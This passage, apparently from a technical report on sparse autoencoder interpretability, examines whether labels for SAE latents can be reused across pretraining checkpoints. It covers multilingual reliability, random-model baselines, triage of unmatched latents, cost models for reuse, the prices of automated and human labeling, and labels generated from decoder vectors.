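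Part of the gap between languages comes from choosing latents that were already active in English and Russian, so Karne treats the measured gap as an upper limit. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem. The test also covers only the last token of each sentence, so a latent that was active earlier in the sentence counts as a miss. Another latent might also have represented the same content.

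Karne suggests that latents respond less reliably to languages and scripts that are rare in the training data. If so, the inputs a latent responds to could change during pretraining as the model sees more of the rarer languages, even if the passages that activate it most strongly are still in English. A held-out sample that is mostly English would not reveal this change. For a multilingual model, it therefore makes sense to fix the share of each language in the sample and score each language separately.

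A high score also doesn't mean a label describes something the model has learned, as the random GPT-2 from Gerasimov and colleagues showed. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, including the step 0 checkpoints. They labeled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels with fuzzing. In many settings, labels for the random models scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. The gap was larger in the smallest models. In a control that gave each token new random noise as input every time the token appeared, scores were close to chance.

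A random network can produce good labels because its activations still carry information about the input token. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a particular word, and a label that names the word is correct. Heap and colleagues conclude that average label scores fail to show that SAEs find more in trained models, but they don't rule out that SAEs do.

They found a clearer difference by measuring how many different tokens a latent responds to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation, over its strongest passages, that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

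$$H=-\sum_t p_t\ln p_t.$$

Token entropy is 0 for a latent that responds only to "firm" and about 3.0 for one that responds equally to 20 different words. In the trained models, it rose in later layers. In the random models, it tended to stay low because their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

Labels from the first checkpoints may therefore be accurate but describe little more than vocabulary. If a label names a single word and the token entropy rises along the lineage, the latent has probably become broader and needs a new label. Constant entropy is less informative, because the "firm" latent could go from firing on every sense of the word to firing on only one while its entropy stayed at 0.

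## Reviewing the unmatched latents and counting the labor saved

Most unmatched latents may not be new to the model. In the earlier example, 38% of latents matched between two checkpoints, and 42% matched between two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same checkpoint. With a dictionary of 32,768 latents, a reviewer would have about 20,000 unmatched latents to review, and random variation in SAE training could account for about 94% of that number.

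A few automatic checks can rank these latents before a person reviews them. The checks should not remove any latents, because each check can miss one that matters. They are also better at finding features that are new to the model than at finding latents that need a label. If the model already had a feature but the old dictionary had no latent for it, the new latent still needs a label, but it can be labeled later.

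### Checks before a person looks

The review starts with activity because a missing match means little for a latent that is active on fewer than about 100 tokens of the sample. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two raters inspected 30 random latents per SAE after removing those that stayed inactive over 100,000 inputs. That is reasonable for estimating how interpretable a typical latent is, but not for finding hazards. A latent for a rare toxin might be active on one token in 10 million. It would have a 37% chance of never being active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and collecting 100 active tokens would take about a billion tokens.

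Running the dictionary on text about the hazard, where the same latent may be active often, is much more efficient. Any latent that still activates too rarely to judge should be listed as unjudged and kept in the count.

The next step is to apply the filter described earlier, which favors latents with a match in a second-seed dictionary of the new checkpoint. The reviewer then looks for a match in any second-seed dictionary of the old checkpoint, which would suggest that the model already had the feature. These checks require only one extra dictionary per checkpoint, because the new checkpoint's second dictionary can be reused when that checkpoint becomes the old one in the next comparison.

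The GPT-2 figures from Gerasimov and colleagues give an idea of how well the two seed checks work. Assume the same recurrence rates as before: 98% for stable latents, 60% for intermediate ones and 2% for unstable ones. The second column below shows how many latents would look new although the model had not changed. The other columns show how likely a truly new latent is to remain, depending on how reliably it recurs:

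| Condition added | Latents that wrongly look new | New latent, recurs 98% | New latent, recurs 60% | New latent, recurs 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match in the old dictionary | 26% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A match in the new checkpoint's second dictionary | 10% | 98% | 60% | 2% |
| No match in the old checkpoint's second dictionary | 4% | 98% | 60% | 2% |

In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the checks cut false candidates from about 4,300 to about 630. But they would also remove nearly every new latent of the least stable kind, and these tend to be rare. Rare new hazards are therefore the most likely to be missed.

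The search through old second-seed dictionaries can also mistake a new latent for an old one. For example, a new latent for companies can pass the similarity threshold with an old latent for the word "firm" in all its senses. Searching more old dictionaries removes more false candidates but makes this mistake more likely.

The last check is whether the latent is part of a split, which containment in an old latent can reveal. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind, "incoherent splitting", in which two latents divide a concept without a clear boundary, for instance by responding to arbitrary subsets of mathematical terms. Each latent looks fine by itself, so a reviewer has to see both together. If the next dictionary divides the concept differently, both latents may look new.

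But a split can also be what a reviewer is looking for. Suppose an old latent responds to chemistry in general and a new one responds only to steps for making a nerve agent. The new latent is active only where the old one is, but the model may have recently learned to distinguish dangerous chemistry from the rest. Labeling teams should send latents from splits to a reviewer with the parent's label, rather than putting them at the bottom of the list.

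### Deciding what a person reads first

Every unmatched latent can have an automatic draft label, because drafts cost about a cent each, or about $40 for all 4,300 latents in the example. A reviewer can then search the drafts for worrying subjects before reading any passages.

Automatic draft labels are not reliable enough to replace reading, though. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined such labels for 50 latents of a Gemma 2 SAE and found that 19 failed their criteria. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven did not reflect that the latent was about the model's next token, two were wrong, and three were hard to read.

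Kim and colleagues built a system that directs a person's attention to such failures. It compares several automatic labels and scores for each latent and suggests which latents to inspect. A person then sorts these into categories such as "well explained" or "noisy", and a classifier extends the judgments to the rest of the dictionary. Three experts used it on 16,384 latents. The approach assumes that latents with similar scores belong in the same category, which may not be true of an unusual latent. The classifier also extends only judgments about quality, so someone still has to write the corrected labels.

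A reviewer should read a random sample of the latents that the checks moved down the list, mainly to estimate how often the checks are wrong. Sampling is a poor way to find a single dangerous latent. If the checks set aside 3,600 latents and a reviewer finds nothing important among 150 of them, up to 2% of the rest, or about 70 latents, could still be important. A better safeguard is to run the whole dictionary on text about known hazards and read every unmatched latent that responds strongly, whatever the other checks found.

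### A cost model for reuse

Let $m$ be the share of latents for which matching supplies an old label, $L$ the cost of writing a fresh label and $v$ the cost of checking an old one. With reuse, the average cost per latent is

$$mv + (1-m)L.$$

Without reuse it is $L$, so the saving as a share of the original cost is

$$m\left(1-\frac{v}{L}\right).$$

| Cost of a check | Saving at $m=0.3$ | Saving at $m=0.75$ |
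|---|---|---|
| 0.2L | 24% | 60% |
| 0.5L | 15% | 37.5% |
| 0.9L | 3% | 7.5% |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. The match rates of 0.3 and 0.75 come from two seed comparisons, on Llama 3 8B and GPT-2, in which the model did not change. Nobody has measured the cost ratio of 0.2 for people checking SAE labels.

The simple model also leaves out several sources of extra work. Some old labels fail the check, so those latents need both the check and a new label. Some wrong labels pass, and correcting the consequences later can take a lot of effort. There is also fixed overhead from the second-seed dictionaries, the pairs a person examines to set the threshold, and the blind review of accepted labels.

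Let $q$ be the share of matched latents whose old label fails the check, $f$ the share whose wrong label passes, $D$ the eventual cost of each wrong label, $F$ the fixed cost and $N$ the number of latents that need labels. The saving per latent is then

$$m\big[(1-q)L - v - fD\big] - \frac{F}{N}.$$

If $v=0.2L$, $q=0.1$, $f=0.02$ and $D=10L$, the expression in square brackets is $0.5L$. If the fixed labor equals the labor for 800 fresh labels and the project needs 32,768 labels, the saving is about 13% at $m=0.3$ and 35% at $m=0.75$, roughly half the simple model's estimates. Reuse would break even at a match rate of about 5%.

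Reuse stops paying much sooner in a small project. With the same assumptions and $m=0.75$, a project needs at least

$$N = \frac{800L}{0.75\times 0.5L} \approx 2{,}100$$

labels to recover the fixed cost. With $m=0.3$ it needs about 5,300. Kim and colleagues note that studies with manual inspection typically cover around a hundred latents. For a project of that size, it would be cheaper to write the labels again, unless it can spread the fixed cost over many checkpoints or needs the second-seed dictionaries anyway.

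Reuse can also stop being worthwhile because errors do too much harm. The expression in brackets falls to zero when $fD=0.7L$. If 2% of wrong labels pass, that point is reached when the harm from each one equals the work of making 35 fresh labels. In a general inventory, a wrong label probably does much less harm than that. A wrong label that hides a hazard can do far more, and no match rate would then justify accepting old labels without closer review.

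Chen, Merullo and colleagues saved 30% to 50% of SAE training compute by starting from an SAE transferred from another model, and the same method might work between checkpoints. But the resulting latents stayed closer to their starting point than latents trained from random weights, so the second-seed control dictionaries should still start from their own random weights and use the full training compute.

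### Share of latents and share of activation

A project can report its coverage as the share of latents with a valid label or as the share of activity that those latents account for. If $\omega_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, the second measure is

$$\frac{\sum_{i\ \text{labeled}}\omega_i}{\sum_i \omega_i}.$$

It is usually the more flattering one, because frequent latents match more often. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, 64 of 16,384 latents are active on each token, so the average latent is active on 0.39% of tokens. Together with their figures for stable and unstable latents, this determines how the activity divides among the groups:

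| Group | Share of latents | Average share of tokens | Share of all activity | Assumed recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 52% | 0.44% | 58.8% | 98% |
| Intermediate | 38% | 0.38% | 36.7% | 60% |
| Unstable | 10% | 0.18% | 4.5% | 2% |

With these figures, about 74% of latents would have a match, but on an average token about 80% of the active latents (51 of 64) would have an old label. Weighting by activation strength would probably raise the 80% further, because stable latents more often have very strong activations.

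The share of latents is the right number for estimating labor, since a rare latent takes at least as long to label as a frequent one. The share of activity is more useful for estimating how much of an ordinary text the labels can describe. A team can raise this share quickly by labeling the most frequent unmatched latents first, but this leaves the rare ones for last. Neither share measures coverage of the latents that matter for safety.

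### What automatic labels cost

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (July 2025) gives the best breakdown of labeling costs. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label 540 latents of Llama 3.2 1B for about $50, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them. The difference is plausible because GPT-4.1 read 40 passages once to write each label, then scored it by judging 100 passages for detection and another 100 for fuzzing.

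If a project reuses these labels and scores each one again, it saves only the labor of writing them. Scoring an old label takes 90% as much labor as writing and scoring a new one, so the saving is at most 10% even if every latent has a match, and 7.5% at a match rate of 0.75. If one in ten old labels then fails the check, the saving disappears, even if the dictionaries add no labor and there are no false matches.

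Other prices vary widely, mainly with the model and the amount of work it does on each latent. In 2024, EleutherAI, a research group that develops labeling software, estimated that its method could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 latents for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Boggust and colleagues estimated that a GPT-2 dictionary of about 25,000 latents would cost $65 with GPT-4o-mini and $1,088 with GPT-4o.

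Agents are more expensive because they form a hypothesis, test it on new text and revise it. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) compared one-shot labels with an agent on 26 latents, using GPT-4o-mini for both. A one-shot label took 7 seconds and an agent's label almost three minutes. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, cost much more per latent. The last column below scales each price to a dictionary of 32,768 latents:

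| Source | Method | Cost per latent | Cost per dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | One-shot, GPT-4o-mini | $0.0002 | $7 |
| EleutherAI | Llama 3.1 | $0.0009 | $28 |
| Boggust and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | $0.003 | $87 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Agent, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $200 |
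| Boggust and colleagues | GPT-4o | $0.04 | $1,450 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | GPT-4.1, writing and scoring | $0.09 | $3,000 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Agent, GPT-5.4 (estimate) | $0.12 | $4,100 |
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | Agent, Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.39 to $1.70 | $13,000 to $56,000 |

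The estimate for GPT-5.4 may be too low. The same calculation gives $0.002 for GPT-4o-mini, but the measured cost was three times as high. The prices also cover different amounts of scoring, so small differences between the rows mean little.

For most of these methods, reuse saves too little money to justify a matching project, but it makes more sense for the most expensive agents. If a label costs $1 and a check costs $0.08, reuse saves 92% of the cost of each matched latent before failures and fixed costs. More expensive labels aren't necessarily better, though. On 27 latents, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent averaged 81.6% across three automatic scores, compared with 83.8% for the one-shot method.

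Cheaper scoring would improve the ratio. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested Jev, a commercial model that chooses among given answers instead of generating text. Detection with 100 passages per latent costs $58 per 100,000 latents with Jev and an estimated $588 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If each label is written at the GPT-4.1 price of about $0.009, a Jev check would cost about 6% as much as a fresh, scored label. At a match rate of 0.75, reuse would then save about 70%, but this is only about $230 for a whole dictionary of 32,768 latents.

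A score that is easy to compute is worthless if it doesn't depend on the label. Chen examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 latents. In the passages that activate a latent, the token with the strongest activation was usually exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the label averaged 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens were marked, but another rule that only counted the marks scored 0.969.

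The language models did not necessarily use the same shortcut, and they rarely did in the few cases that could reveal it. But a project that relies on automatic checks should also score each passage set with another latent's label. In Chen's detection test on 50 latents, Jev scored 0.803 with the right labels and 0.504 with shuffled ones, as one would hope.

An old automatic label that still fits may be worth keeping even where reuse saves no money. If a language model writes new labels at every checkpoint, their wording will change even when the latents do not, and readers may mistake the new wording for a change in the model.

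### How long people take

Reuse could save the most on human labels, but none of these studies reports a measured time per label. If we guess that a fresh label takes five minutes, labeling 32,768 latents would take about 2,700 hours. Under the fuller cost model's assumptions, reuse would save about 340 of those hours at a match rate of 0.3 and 960 at 0.75. These savings are proportional to the guessed time per label.

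The closest evidence on the cost of human checking comes from vision models. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid people online to judge whether a description applied to an image. Checking one description of one neuron on every image, with three raters, would cost about $600. They chose the most informative images and combined the ratings statistically, which reduced the total for their study from $108,000 to $720, or about $4 per description. *Beyond Top Activations*, a newer version of the study, reports a reduction of about 40-fold instead of 150-fold, which would mean about $15 per description.

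Checking a label for text is probably slower, since a rater has to read a passage instead of glancing at a picture. The raters also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time, even for simple concepts such as "lizard". Several people, or one well-trained person, would therefore have to check each passage, and either option raises $v$.

Another problem is that human labels can score poorly on automatic checks. Parkhamchuk and Payne asked interpretability researchers to label 27 latents, giving them access to the full range of activating text and to experiments on the model. The researchers' labels averaged 58% in detection, compared with 85% for one-shot automatic labels. One expert wrote that a latent responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That label scored 59%, while the simpler label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5%.

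Parkhamchuk and Payne think the experts' labels were more accurate but harder for a language model to apply. If so, a careful human label could start with such a low score that it can't fall much when the latent changes. For these labels, a person should look at the passages on which the old and new latents disagree, so the check takes more work.

### Labels written from decoder vectors

Another way to save work is to train a model that can label any latent directly. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do this using only the decoder vector. They give a language model a fixed prompt that asks for an explanation and add the latent's decoder vector to the model's activations at one layer. If $h$ is an activation vector in the chosen part of the prompt, $\bar n$ the average length of these vectors and $v_i$ the decoder vector, the new activation is

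$$h' = h + \alpha\,\bar n\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength, normally 0.2. The layers after this point then generate the label. Meng and colleagues trained these layers on up to 48,000 latents that already had good labels on Neuronpedia, a public database.

Another language model judged whether each new label agreed with the existing one. In the best setting, layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, 56% of labels agreed in a strictly filtered sample of 1,000 latents, compared with about 1% without the training. The trained labeling model reached 66% agreement, without further training, on a second dictionary for that layer with 65,000 latents instead of 262,000. So it can label a new dictionary for the same model and layer without anyone matching latents.

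These figures are hard to interpret as accuracy. The test latents all had clear labels, which many latents lack, but some disagreements favor the new method. For example, Neuronpedia describes one latent as "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new label is "forever", the word on which the latent is consistently most active.

The trained model would probably not work on another checkpoint without adjustment, because it interprets directions in one activation space, and McCann's results suggest that this space can rotate considerably during pretraining. Meng and colleagues found that halving the strength of the added vector made little difference, but they did not test errors in its direction or changes of checkpoint.

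An adapter, an affine map fitted on ordinary text, transferred the method between models. Compared with training each model on its own labels, the adapter raised agreement from 15% to 17% for latents of a 1B model but lowered it from 39% to 32% for those of a 4B model. Transfer is probably easier between checkpoints of one model, because they have the same tokens and dimensions.

But an adapter, like the affine maps discussed earlier, can also hide what the model has learned. In the "firm" example, it would map the new vectors for both senses to the single old vector. A labeling model trained on the old checkpoint would therefore give both new latents the same label.

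A team could instead retrain the labeling model at each checkpoint, using old labels that passed their checks. At a match rate of 0.3, a dictionary of 32,768 latents would supply about 9,800 examples, and Meng and colleagues reached 41% agreement using only 1,500. But the checkpoint must be able to write a sensible label. Even a finished 1B model scored only 4% to 20% in the strict and looser general samples, so early checkpoints of a small model are unlikely to work. The matched latents would also be more stable than the unmatched ones that need labels.

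The financial saving is limited in any case, because the method replaces writing a label but not scoring it. Its main advantage for checkpoint work may be that it needs no activating text. It could suggest labels for latents that activate too rarely to judge otherwise, as long as reviewers treat these labels as guesses about where to look.

### Whether anyone has measured the saving

No published study seems to have measured how much work reusing labels across pretraining checkpoints saves. *From Input to Output* (2026) measured the benefits of reusing labeling skills rather than the labels themselves. Its labeling agent builds up general skills while it works on a series of latents. When the agent applied these skills to another model and SAE, it needed fewer rounds of revision and fewer tokens for 100 latents, and its labels scored better.

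A matching project could easily measure the labor saved directly. A team could randomly divide some matched latents into two groups, give reviewers the old labels for only one group, and record how long each latent takes, including any corrections. If times typically vary by about 60% of their average, 25 latents per group would usually be enough to detect a halving of the average time. Other reviewers should then judge all the final labels without knowing which group they came from, because people who see an old label may work faster by accepting its mistakes.
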